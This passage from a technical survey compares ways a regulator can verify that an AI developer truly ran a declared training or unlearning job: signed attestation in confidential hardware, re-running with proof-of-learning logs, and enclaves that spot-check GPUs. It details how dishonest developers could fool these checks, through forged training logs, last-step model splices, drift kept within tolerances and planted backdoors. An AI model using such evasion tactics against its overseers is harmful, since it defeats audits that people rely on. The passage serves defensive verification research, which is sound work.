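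Neither kind of challenge stops the developer from trying many seeds. Guo and colleagues describe their record as an existence proof that at least one execution of the code turned these inputs into these outputs, which also describes PAL\*M. For signed answers to prompts, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest challenges that expire. If a challenge expired after six hours, each GPU would have time for only one four-and-a-half-hour run, but a developer with a hundred GPUs could still try a hundred seeds. Specifying the seed in the order would be a better defence.

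### Hashing a dataset that stays on disk

The program can load a small dataset into protected memory, where the host cannot change it, and hash it once. This would work for the example's 52,000 records, which take up only 85 MB. Some training sets are hundreds of gigabytes, and the usual software leaves these on disk and fetches records as needed. The host controls the disk, so the program has to hash each record as it arrives.

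An ordinary running hash depends on the order in which the records come in. Training programs usually draw them at random, so every run would give the dataset a different fingerprint. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. (A multiset is a collection without an order in which an item can occur more than once.) Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, invented it to detect tampering with a computer's memory. PAL\*M's version is

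H = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) mod q

where dᵢ is the record at position i in the dataset, ‖ means joining the two pieces of text together, h is an ordinary hash read as a number, and q is a large prime. "Mod q" means the remainder after division by q.

Suppose a dataset has three records, A, B and C, and that hashing each record with its position gives h(A‖1) = 7, h(B‖2) = 12 and h(C‖3) = 30. The product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by the prime 101, so the regulator expects the fingerprint 96. Suppose also that h(B‖1) = 64, h(A‖2) = 19 and h(A‖3) = 53, and that h(X‖2) = 45 for a forged record X.

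| What happens | Product | Remainder mod 101 |
|---|---|---|
| The program reads 1, 2, 3 and the host is honest | 7 × 12 × 30 | 96 |
| The program reads 3, 1, 2 and the host is honest | 30 × 7 × 12 | 96 |
| The host replaces B with X | 7 × 45 × 30 | 57 |
| The host exchanges A and B | 64 × 19 × 30 | 19 |
| The host returns A again in place of C | 7 × 12 × 53 | 8 |
| C never arrives | 7 × 12 | 84 |

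The fourth row shows why the program hashes each record together with its position. If it hashed the records alone, swapping A and B would leave the same three factors in the product, and the fingerprint would not change.

With a prime as small as 101 the scheme is useless, because a forger who tried about a hundred versions of X would probably find one with the hash 12. PAL\*M uses a prime of 2,048 bits, which has over 600 decimal digits. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding two collections with the same product is then as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the power x for which gˣ leaves the remainder y, given g and y. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for suitable large primes. The scheme needs no secret key, so a regulator that has the dataset can compute the fingerprint itself.

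That proof treats h as a random function over the whole range up to q. SHA-256, which PAL\*M uses underneath, outputs only 256 bits, so a careful implementation has to expand the result to the full 2,048 bits. Whoever reviews the code for the regulator should check that it does.

The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once. A second pass over the data would square the fingerprint (96 × 96 leaves 25). A regulator could allow for this if it knew the number of passes, but the proof by Chantasantitam and colleagues is for a single pass. For programs that use only part of a dataset, they suggest a Merkle tree, which takes about 16 hashes per lookup for 52,000 records. The tree shows that each record the program read was genuine, but every check would still pass if the program read only half the records, whereas the multiset hash would come out wrong.

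A removal order would probably identify the dataset by an ordinary file hash. PAL\*M can link the two kinds of fingerprint by computing both from the same data and signing the pair. On a sample of BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, this took 3.65 milliseconds per record, so the records in the example would take about three minutes.

### Does the fingerprint fix the order of use?

The fingerprint doesn't show the order in which the program used the records. The first two rows of the table have the same fingerprint, although the program read the records in different orders. Each hash includes the record's position in the dataset, not when the program used it. The order of use matters because it determines which eight records go into each step and what the model has already learned by then.

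The fingerprint reveals reordering by the host. The program chooses which position to request, and if the host returns a different record, the fingerprint changes.

The order in which the program uses the records depends on its measured code and its random seed. If the approved image contains the code that shuffles the records, and the seed is in the settings file that the program hashes, only one order is possible and anybody with those files can work it out. If the program takes its seed from the clock, the regulator cannot tell from the signed record which order it used.

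### What the formal check proves

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. In the model, the attacker controls the network, the disk and the host, but cannot break hashes or forge signatures. The researchers checked four cases, combining data in memory or on disk with a public or secret output.

Tamarin confirmed that the protocol does not leak the signing keys. It also confirmed that a regulator accepts a quote only if the host started the virtual machine from the measured image, Intel's signing program checked the authentication code before signing the quote, the virtual machine loaded the stated inputs into protected memory before using them, and the output is the result of running the named operation on those inputs.

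For data on disk, Tamarin does not check the whole argument. The model includes a restriction, a rule that Tamarin takes as given, that two runs with the same multiset of records must have read them in the same sequence. This holds in the model because the modelled program always asks for record 1, then record 2, and so on, but the first two rows of the table break it. Chantasantitam and colleagues separately prove by hand that if the fingerprint matches, the program received the right record for every position it asked for, which is a strong guarantee against a dishonest host. But Tamarin's further result, that equal fingerprints imply equal outputs, does not carry over to two runs that shuffle their data with different seeds.

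The model also treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit because it assumes they set up their encrypted session before the virtual machine launches. In practice, the driver sets up the session from inside the running virtual machine, so the regulator still needs separate evidence about the driver.

### What it cost to produce the records

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported averages. They gave overhead as a share of the total time, including attestation. The last column below uses their printed times to show the extra time relative to the baseline, the more common measure.

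| Job | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Reported overhead | Extra time over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 training, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% | 0.01% |
| GPT-2 training, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.19% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% | 1.4% |
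| Gemma-3-4B fine-tuning, data on disk | 361.82 min | 369.56 min | 2.09% | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-Mini fine-tuning, data on disk | 168.16 min | 170.48 min | 2.27% | 1.4% |
| Preprocessing a hundredth of BookCorpus, data in memory | 236.66 s | 237.70 s | 0.44% | 0.4% |
| Preprocessing a hundredth of BookCorpus, data on disk | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.64% | 60% |

The highest fine-tuning overhead reported, 2.27% for Phi-4-Mini, does not match the printed times, but the overhead calculated from those times is also small. For Llama, the attested run with data on disk finished sooner than the unattested run with data in memory, so the choice between memory and disk affected the running time more than attestation did.

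The figures vary so much because the multiset hash takes about the same time for every record, between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds, whatever the program does with it. Fine-tuning Llama took about 311 milliseconds of other work per record, so the hash added little. Training the much smaller GPT-2 took 43 milliseconds. Preprocessing, which is mostly cutting text into tokens, took about 4 milliseconds, so the hash makes up a large part of the job. That high percentage matters little because preprocessing is quick and the developer does it once per dataset. At 2.57 milliseconds each, hashing the example's 52,000 records would take a little over two minutes.

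An elliptic-curve version of the multiset hash cut hashing overhead by 47% in one test. The running time of the simple form tested varies with the data, which could leak information about private records, so the researchers recommend it only for public datasets.

All of these comparisons start from a job that already runs inside an Intel confidential virtual machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues left out a baseline without one because earlier work had measured that overhead. So 1.4% is the overhead of adding a signed record for a developer who already uses confidential computing. Other developers would also take on the overhead of the virtual machine. ExclaveFL's figure of under 12% includes both overheads, which is one reason it is higher.

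### One GPU, and a program that must behave

The experiments used one H100, and PAL\*M assumes that the model's weights fit into the GPU's memory. That is realistic for the example, but the largest models train on thousands of GPUs. The multiset hash would help, because each machine could fingerprint its own share of the data and the verifier could multiply the results. In the small example, a machine with A and B would report 84, a machine with C would report 30, and the product again leaves a remainder of 96. But machines that train together also exchange gradients or weights throughout the run, and a fingerprint of the data does not cover those. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work, including what happens when some machines are dishonest.

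Side channels, like physical attacks, lie outside what they set out to defend against, which matters when the suspect owns the machine.

Another objection concerns software. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that evidence of this kind remains static even when it includes the hashes of inputs and outputs, and cannot by itself reveal a problem inside the protected environment during the run. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis that presents PAL\*M, notes that static attestation misses, for example, attacks that load a malicious model file or corrupt the weights in memory after the system has started.

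Hashing the inputs partly addresses the first of these. If the developer has published the hash of its old model, the regulator will notice if it substitutes a booby-trapped file, provided that the program hashes the file before interpreting its contents. A file that takes over the program before then can also control the hashing, and the processor will sign whatever hashes the program supplies. Hashing also doesn't help if the published model was booby-trapped from the start.

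One way to keep a compromised step from affecting the next is to isolate each operation from the others. ExclaveFL uses a separate virtual machine for each kind of task, which adds communication between the machines. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage* proposes isolating operations inside a single confidential virtual machine, with extra checks built into the software and a small layer of virtual firmware.

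## The case for re-running the work

A signed record is only as trustworthy as the key inside the chip that signed it, and supporters of re-running would rather not depend on such a key. If the regulator has the old model, the program, the data, the settings and the random seed, it can run the job on its own machine and check whether it produces the developer's new model. The regulator doesn't have to trust a signature from Intel or NVIDIA, and the developer doesn't need a trusted execution environment.

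In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) argue for re-running the work. They point out that the clients of a trusted execution environment lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. They also found re-running much faster than cryptographic proof. Training and auditing a logistic regression took them 7 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for the same regression with a zero-knowledge proof. However, re-running requires the auditor to see the model and the data.

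### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known form of this check. It is meant for owners who have to show that they, and not a thief, trained a model, and for companies that outsource training to machines they don't trust. The regulator's position is closer to that of the companies.

The trainer keeps a log as it works. Every k steps it saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights at that moment. For every step it also notes which records it used, a hash of those records and the settings. The verifier can then check the log as follows:

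1. It checks where the training started. If the trainer claims a random start, a statistical test shows whether the first weights look like random numbers of the right kind. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. It picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first one and repeats the k steps with the records in the log.
3. It measures the distance between its own result and the trainer's next checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance is within a set tolerance.

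The regulator in the example only needs to know that the run started from the model in service, which a published hash establishes. It does not need a proof for the whole original training of Llama-3.1-8B, although the first step, taken literally, would require one.

Each segment starts from a saved checkpoint, so the verifier can re-run some segments and skip the rest. Jia and colleagues proposed checking only the largest weight changes in each pass over the data, since the steps in a real training run tend to be small and a forger would probably have to make a large one somewhere.

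Re-running the work in short segments turned out to be essential. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. When they repeated it one step at a time, the results differed from the original by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run in one go, the difference was about 96% of that distance.

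### Why two GPUs disagree

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in that order gives 1. If the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, the exact answer is −65,503, which the format cannot represent. The computer rounds this to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

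A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of threads, and different GPUs split it differently. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two NVIDIA models. The A100 gave 0.0020, which is right to within rounding, and the L40S gave 0. Training consists largely of such sums, and each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences grow.

Software settings don't make training reproducible across GPU types. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software version, the same seed and the deterministic options switched on, and still got different weights. On GPUs of the same type, they got identical results every time.

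The regulator could therefore buy its own H100, if the developer used deterministic settings. But a regulator that distrusts the chip maker gains little from a second chip by the same maker, since a back door could affect both runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests having the developer convert its program to run on hardware that the verifier trusts, but this brings back the variation in results between different hardware.

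### Room inside the tolerance

A tolerance wide enough to accept honest differences also accepts some dishonest ones. The verifier starts each segment from the developer's checkpoint, so errors don't carry over from one check to the next. A developer could therefore push the weights in the same direction by slightly less than the tolerance in every segment. Over 65 segments, the pushes could add up to nearly 65 times the tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), which applies the logging idea to unlearning, notes a related weakness, which is that several different checkpoints may pass because the verifier compares two models by a single distance.

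Forging a whole log also took little compute. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, fabricated logs without doing any training. Every recorded change in these logs was far smaller than the tolerance. Two changes that small cannot differ by more than the tolerance, whatever produced them, so the forgeries passed even when the verifier re-ran every step. The researchers also fooled a verifier that checked only the five largest changes in each pass, because the forger could decide which changes those would be.

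The forger they considered had stolen a finished model and wanted a training history for it. A developer under a removal order might similarly want a plausible training history that leads from the old model to one that still contains the material.

As a partial remedy, Fang and colleagues tied the tolerance to the size of each change instead of fixing it in advance. This stopped every forgery known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust check of this kind without a better theory of how training behaves.

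### Making the numbers match exactly

If the second run matches the first bit for bit, the regulator can compare hashes and needs no tolerance for differences. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across GPU types by having the trainer compute with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. The errors are usually in the extra digits, so rounding removes them.

Rounding fails to make the two runs match when a value falls close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 0.734999 and the auditor's computes 0.735001, rounding to two digits gives 0.73 and 0.74, and the runs diverge from there. The trainer therefore logs "down" for this value, and the auditor rounds down too. The trainer logs a direction only for values near a midpoint, because copying the direction elsewhere can create a mismatch. If the trainer rounds 0.729999 up to 0.73, an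 auditor who also rounds up would turn 0.730001 into 0.74.

With this method, the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model GPT-2 came out identical on all three GPU types. Using an unoptimized prototype, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Auditors had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step. GPT-2 has about a seventieth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, so these ratios may not hold for the Llama example.

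A dishonest trainer could choose its logged roundings to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it would gain little, because it could only select among models trained with the correct data and settings.

Exact matching also makes disputes easy to settle. Both sides hash their checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare the branches below, halving the search each time until they reach the first checkpoint where they differ. With 6,500 steps and a hash for each, this takes 13 rounds. A judge then repeats only that step to see who is right. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

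Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, took a different route at the company Gensyn. They wrote a library, RepOps, in which every operation gives the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors:

| Why chips differ | Rule in RepOps |
|---|---|
| Each adds up a long sum in its own order | One fixed order on every chip |
| Some compute a × b + c with one rounding, others with two | Always two |
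| Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero | All do |
| Each draws different random numbers from the same seed | Each number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence |

Gensyn used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on a cluster. The order of the training data depends on the seed and the dataset, not on the number of machines, so an auditor can repeat any step of the cluster's work on one device. Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. No single auditor could repeat the entire run on ordinary hardware, so Gensyn plans for many independent auditors to certify different steps.

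Adding numbers in a fixed order is slower than adding them in the order the hardware would otherwise use. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed in one rewrite that fixes the order, which was designed for running models rather than training them. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, has a training system that is deterministic from end to end, so exact repetition is no longer confined to small experiments.

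Badash and colleagues' method requires no change to the original run. They sent chosen numbers through the part of NVIDIA's GPUs that multiplies matrices, worked out the order in which it adds and the points at which it rounds, and wrote a CPU program that does the same. The program reproduced every multiplication they tried, including 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, for three generations of GPU, including the H100's. The auditor needs to know only which GPU the developer used. The tests covered matrix multiplication rather than complete training runs, and imitating a GPU on other hardware is slow. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead of emulating AI chips at around 10,000 times the original. At that rate, one step of the example, which took about 2.5 seconds on the H100, would take about seven hours, which would be tolerable for a single disputed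 step but impractical for all 6,500.

### How many steps to repeat

A run of a million steps on thousands of GPUs would need a second cluster of similar size for a full repeat, so verifiers of large runs have to sample. Suppose the regulator re-runs each step with probability p, choosing independently each time, and c steps are false. It misses any one false step with probability 1 − p, and it misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᶜ. Therefore

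chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᶜ

This assumes that re-running a false step always exposes it, which holds for exact comparison but not with a loose tolerance. With p = 1% and c = 300, the chance of missing everything is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the regulator detects the fraud about 95% of the time. Smaller frauds fare better:

| False steps | 1% of steps re-run | 10% re-run | 50% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
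| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the length of the run. In a run of a million steps, 300 false steps are 0.03% of the work, and a cheat may well need that many to have much effect. In the example, 300 false steps would be nearly 5% of the work, and the developer could need far fewer to cheat. Donaghy and colleagues reject sampled checks for a similar reason, citing research in which a few data points were enough to plant a back door.

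In the worst case, the developer needs only one false step. It could do 6,499 steps of real unlearning and then, at the last step, substitute a model that still contains the material. A regulator sampling 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of catching this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls such splices "glue-ing" attacks and recommends running a test that takes little compute on every segment, instead of one that takes a lot on a few. For example, the regulator could measure how far the weights moved at each step, which would reveal a sudden return to the old model. The developer could hide the return by spreading it over many steps, but each of those steps would be false and the sample could catch it. The regulator should also re-run the final stretch every time. An earlier splice would help the developer less, because the remaining steps would continue the unlearning.

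The regulator must randomly choose which steps to re-run, and only after the developer has submitted hashes of all the checkpoints and data. Otherwise the developer could do the chosen steps honestly and invent the rest.

Sampling is also less likely to catch fraud if the developer saves checkpoints rarely. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the example has 65 segments. A developer could pack 300 false steps into three of them, so c in the formula would be 3. A regulator that re-runs each segment with a probability of 1% would catch the fraud about 3% of the time, instead of 95%.

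To have a 95% chance of catching a single false step, the regulator has to re-run 95% of the steps, so it may as well re-run them all. In the example, a full re-run takes one H100 about four and a half hours, or somewhat longer with exact matching. If the final hash matches, that rules out a false step or an undeclared 6,501st step. Sampling makes sense mainly for runs too large to repeat, and the later comparison of total costs discusses how large that is.

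### A program that cheats every time it runs

An exact match still shows only that the declared program produces the declared model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a program that appears to train a model but overwrites the weights with finished ones hidden in the training data. The program would do the same on the regulator's machine, and the hashes would match.

The report proposes restricting what the program can do. One function would compute the model's error on a batch, another would compute the gradients, and a third would update the weights using only a short, simple formula based on the gradients. The regulator could replace the gradient function with its own and see whether the result changes. These restrictions would stop the program from copying in finished weights directly. However, the report lists reliable tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved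 problems, and signed records are also vulnerable to this kind of deception.

### Keeping the checkpoints

For sampling to work, the developer has to keep the states from which the regulator might want to start. Jia and colleagues give the storage as the number of steps divided by k, times the size of the model. That formula counts only weights, but to repeat a segment exactly the regulator also needs the optimizer state. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running figures for every weight, so at the same precision each checkpoint is three times as large. For one pass over the example's data this gives:

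| Checkpoint saved every | Number | Weights only | With optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 6,500 | 97.5 TB | 292.5 TB |
| 10 steps | 650 | 9.75 TB | 29 TB |
| 100 steps | 65 | 975 GB | 2.9 TB |
| Full pass | 1 | 15 GB | 45 GB |

These figures assume that the run changes all the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained only an adapter, and a developer who does the same can save the old model once and only the adapter at each checkpoint. If the adapter were 1% of the model's size, saving it every 100 steps would take less than 10 GB.

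If a re-run matches the original exactly, the developer can recompute intermediate states instead of storing them. The developer keeps a 32-byte hash of the state after every step, about 208 KB in all. If the regulator asks for the state after step 4,000, the developer repeats the run up to that point and checks the result against the stored hash. This works with RepOps, or with deterministic settings on the same type of GPU.

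The rounding method also needs a log. For GPT-2, the log took about 18 MB per step, less than a hundredth of the storage needed to save the weights at every step. Over 6,500 steps, the log would total about 117 GB. Llama-3.1-8B would need more because its layers produce larger outputs.

### What the re-runner gets to see

Unlike signing, re-running requires the regulator to see both the weights and the records. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is secret, their scheme works only with auditors the trainer is willing to show it to.

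Jia and colleagues limit the disclosure of data by having the trainer publish hashes of its records at the start and hand over the records themselves only for the segments that the verifier picks. A regulator that sampled 1% of the steps in the example would see about 520 of the 52,000 records. This does not protect the weights, because to repeat even one step, the regulator needs the complete model from just before it.

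Re-running an unlearning operation exposes the data it was meant to remove. Xue and colleagues define an unlearning method as an operation on the old model and the data it should forget. To repeat it, the regulator needs the records that somebody asked the developer to delete and the model that still reflects them. The developer therefore has to keep both until the audit is over and show them to another party. A prompt audit, followed by confirmed deletion on both sides, would shorten the exposure but not avoid it.

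### A data centre that both sides trust

One answer is to repeat the run in what *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls a trusted cluster, a place that neither side controls alone. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips, so the developer cannot rig the result. The developer controls what leaves the building. It watches the operators and their screens, makes sure nobody carries out a storage device, and blocks network connections and radio signals, if necessary by enclosing the room in metal. The verifier takes away only an agreed amount of information, such as whether the hashes matched.

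Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose partial re-running in such a cluster and call the infrastructure "a tall order". They had rival states and very large training runs in mind. Two governments would have to agree on the supply chain of every component. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists building these clusters among the work still to do.

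The example needs much less. One server with a single H100, in a locked room that the regulator and the developer guard together, could repeat the whole run in an afternoon. The developer would bring the weights and records on a disk and watch it be wiped or destroyed at the end. The regulator would still have to trust the chip in the server, but it could choose the chip and keep it away from the developer until the audit.

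## The case for a small trusted component that checks an untrusted GPU

Re-running requires the developer to show the regulator its weights and records, and signing the whole run as it happens requires a GPU with confidential mode. Some researchers think a combination of the two methods can give the regulator a signed record without either requirement. A program in an enclave, a trusted execution environment on the CPU, recomputes a sample of the work done by ordinary GPUs and signs only if every result it checked was correct.

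The case rests largely on the hardware companies already own. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* lists NVIDIA's V100, A100 and RTX 4090 among the GPUs with no trusted execution environment, and notes that companies replace GPUs slowly because GPUs are so expensive. Server processors with confidential virtual machines are already common. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built such a checker for running models rather than training them, and note in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* that it works with any GPU.

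The enclave is too slow to do all the work itself. In tests reported in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, training language models entirely on a protected CPU took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on a GPU. At that rate, the example run would take about a day and a half instead of four and a half hours.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and a matrix product is much easier to check than to compute. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for checking matrix products in 1977, and *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses it to let an enclave hand a neural network's matrix products to an untrusted GPU.

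Suppose the enclave asks the GPU to multiply A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The right answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a matrix C with 51 in the last place. The enclave secretly draws two random numbers, say s = (2, 3), and checks whether C × s equals A × (B × s):

- B × s = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)
- A × (28, 38) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)
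- C × s = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 51×3) = (104, 239)

The second numbers differ, so the GPU's answer is wrong. If the enclave had drawn (2, 0), the false entry would have been multiplied by zero and the check would have passed. When the enclave draws each number from ten possibilities, this error passes one time in ten, and no other wrong answer is more likely to pass. A second draw cuts that to one in a hundred. The enclave must keep the draw secret, because a GPU with access to s = (2, 3) could return 46 and 48 in the bottom row and pass the check, since 46×2 + 48×3 is also 236.

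The test takes 3n² multiplications for matrices with n rows and columns, compared with n³ for the ordinary method. For two-by-two matrices the test takes more multiplications (12 instead of 8), but for n = 4,096 it takes about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

The guarantee holds for exact arithmetic, so Tramèr and Boneh rounded everything in their networks to whole numbers, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. GPUs normally train with rounded decimals, so even an honestly computed product fails an exact test. Chen and colleagues therefore accept small differences and draw the random vector s from a normal distribution. By their formula, an error ten times the tolerance has about an 8% chance of passing one check and about a three-in-a-million chance of passing five.

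### GOAT

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) extended the idea to training. Its enclave, which used Intel's SGX, sets the starting weights, picks the records for each step and supplies the random numbers the network needs. The GPU computes the gradients and passes them to the enclave, which clips them (cuts them down to a narrow range) and updates the weights. The enclave also picks steps at random, saves what it needs to repeat them, and recomputes their gradients while the GPU continues training. Using the matrix test made this check about 2.2 times as fast for one family of image classifiers but only 1.2 times as fast for another.

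Gradient clipping is essential to the design. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues acknowledge that without it, an attacker could in theory succeed with a single, extremely large false gradient, which a random check would probably miss. Clipping limits the size of each gradient, so the attacker has to cheat over many steps. The researchers tested this by planting back doors in classifiers of traffic signs, handwritten digits and small photographs. The attacker trained honestly at first, then added doctored images until the back door worked, stopped, and started again if the effect faded.

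The GOAT paper reports that its system runs 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside the enclave. The upper end of that range requires a long run. In the paper's example, an attacker cheats on five steps in every 100,000, and an enclave that checks 10% of steps catches this with a probability above 99.9%. By the paper's formula, reaching that probability takes a run of about 1.4 million steps. In a run of 100,000 steps with five false ones, the same enclave would catch the attacker about 41% of the time.

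For the regulator, the most useful feature is that the enclave holds the weights, so the developer can't substitute another model at the last step. The developer can only submit a false gradient, which the enclave clips before using.

If no check fails, the enclave signs

SHA256( SHA256(weights) ‖ version number ‖ SHA256(dataset) ‖ client's public key )

where the client is the party that supplied the data. The message has no hash of an old model because GOAT trains from scratch. For an unlearning run, the enclave would have to add that hash and one for the settings.

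### Training with honest noise

The most developed system of this kind, in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, certifies differentially private training, which uses noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person. Formally, a training method M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

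With ε = 2, including a person's record can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. The usual training method computes a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any longer than a limit C, sums them, and adds random noise in proportion to C.

Noise also makes the model worse, so a developer has a reason to add less than it declares, or none. The developer might also try to predict the noise and submit a gradient that cancels it. The paper cites researchers who found the protection turned off in a component of Apple's differential privacy software.

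In this system the enclave is a whole AMD confidential virtual machine, and it divides the work with the GPU as follows:

| Kept in the enclave | Sent to the GPU |
|---|---|
| Random seeds for the noise and for choosing records | Computing each record's gradient |
| Authoritative weights and optimizer state | Clipping and averaging the gradients |
| Privacy settings and the final update | Keeping a matching copy of the model |
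| Choice of steps to check, and the checks | |

Each step then goes like this:

1. The GPU computes the clipped average gradient and commits to it by sending it to the enclave.
2. The enclave rejects any gradient longer than C, then secretly decides, with a probability of 10%, whether to check this step.
3. If it picks the step, it saves the current state and queues the job for background workers, which recompute the whole gradient from the same records.
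4. The enclave releases the seed for this step's noise. It and the GPU add the same noise and update their copies of the model, so the enclave never has to send the weights back.
5. After the last step, the enclave waits for all the checks to finish. Only then does it release the model with a certificate. One failed check stops the run.

The GPU and the CPU round differently, so the enclave has to tolerate small differences between their results. In proof-of-learning, a forger could exploit the tolerance at every step. Here the enclave adds up the differences it finds on checked steps and stops the run when the total passes a limit. If a difference is unusually large, it recomputes the gradient at higher precision, and it accepts only a limited number of these cases. For GPT-2, a developer has at most a 5% chance of passing the checks with tolerated errors that add up to more than about 9.5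 times the largest gradient allowed in one step.

These limits come from honest trial runs on the same kinds of GPU and CPU, and a new kind of GPU needs new trials. The researchers tested the final settings on only one new run with complete measurements, and it passed easily. A regulator would want someone other than the developer to do the trials, because the developer would benefit from loose limits.

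The researchers measured the overhead against the same private training on one GPU with no checks. The table gives four of their eight language-model results:

| Model and task | 10% of steps checked | 15% checked | All training in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, text from structured data (WebNLG) | 5.6% | 11.8% | 9.2 times as long |
| GPT-2 medium, text from structured data (E2E) | 4.4% | 14.2% | 8.4 times |
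| RoBERTa base, inference between sentences | 14.9% | 26.3% | 8.0 times |
| RoBERTa large, inference between sentences | 13.5% | 30.2% | 8.5 times |

The overhead stays low as long as the background workers keep up with the GPU. A check of RoBERTa large takes 3.4 times as much computing as one of RoBERTa base, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting when 15% of RoBERTa large's steps are checked. Checks of an image classifier take far more computing, and checking only 5% of its steps added 30.6% overhead.

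### During the run or after it

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) audits fine-tuning that a client outsources to a provider. The auditor replays sampled steps after the run, and again has to see the model and the records. To save work, the auditor concentrates on steps where the error or weight change reported by the provider seems odd. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate. But when the provider skipped updates and the figures looked normal, the audit took 38% longer than random sampling.

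An enclave that checks during the run already holds the correct state before each step, so the developer doesn't have to store a long series of checkpoints. The GPU commits to its gradient before the enclave decides whether to check it, so the developer can't choose to cheat only on steps that won't be checked. The recomputation happens on the developer's machine, and the regulator doesn't see the records or the weights unless the developer releases them. A false gradient can enter the model before its check finishes, but the model gets no certificate until the check is done.

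*Trusting What You Cannot See* checks the run after training instead of during it. Its GPUs train without an enclave and log hashes of intermediate results. The customer then picks blocks of the run, each covering a few layers over a few steps, and an enclave at the provider recomputes them. The argument for waiting is that a provider can watch an enclave during the run, learn how often it checks and which parts it favours, and cheat elsewhere. In the private training system, the enclave makes each decision independently at random, so seeing it check the last step doesn't help the developer predict the next decision. But the researchers' analysis of that system excludes timing leaks that reveal a decision before the GPU commits.

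Waiting also adds overhead. Logging made fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B take 18% to 36% longer and used 131 to 201 GB of storage for every 2,048 records, which would be roughly 3 to 5 TB for the 52,000 records in the example.

### Rare cheating

If the enclave samples 10% of steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps, but only a 10% chance of catching a single false step. The researchers accept this because they think a few false steps gain a developer little. They tried three attacks that steer the model towards one trained without noise. With 50 false steps, results improved by less than one point on every task but one, which improved by about 2.3 points. Attempts to work out whose records were in the training data did no better than against honestly trained models.

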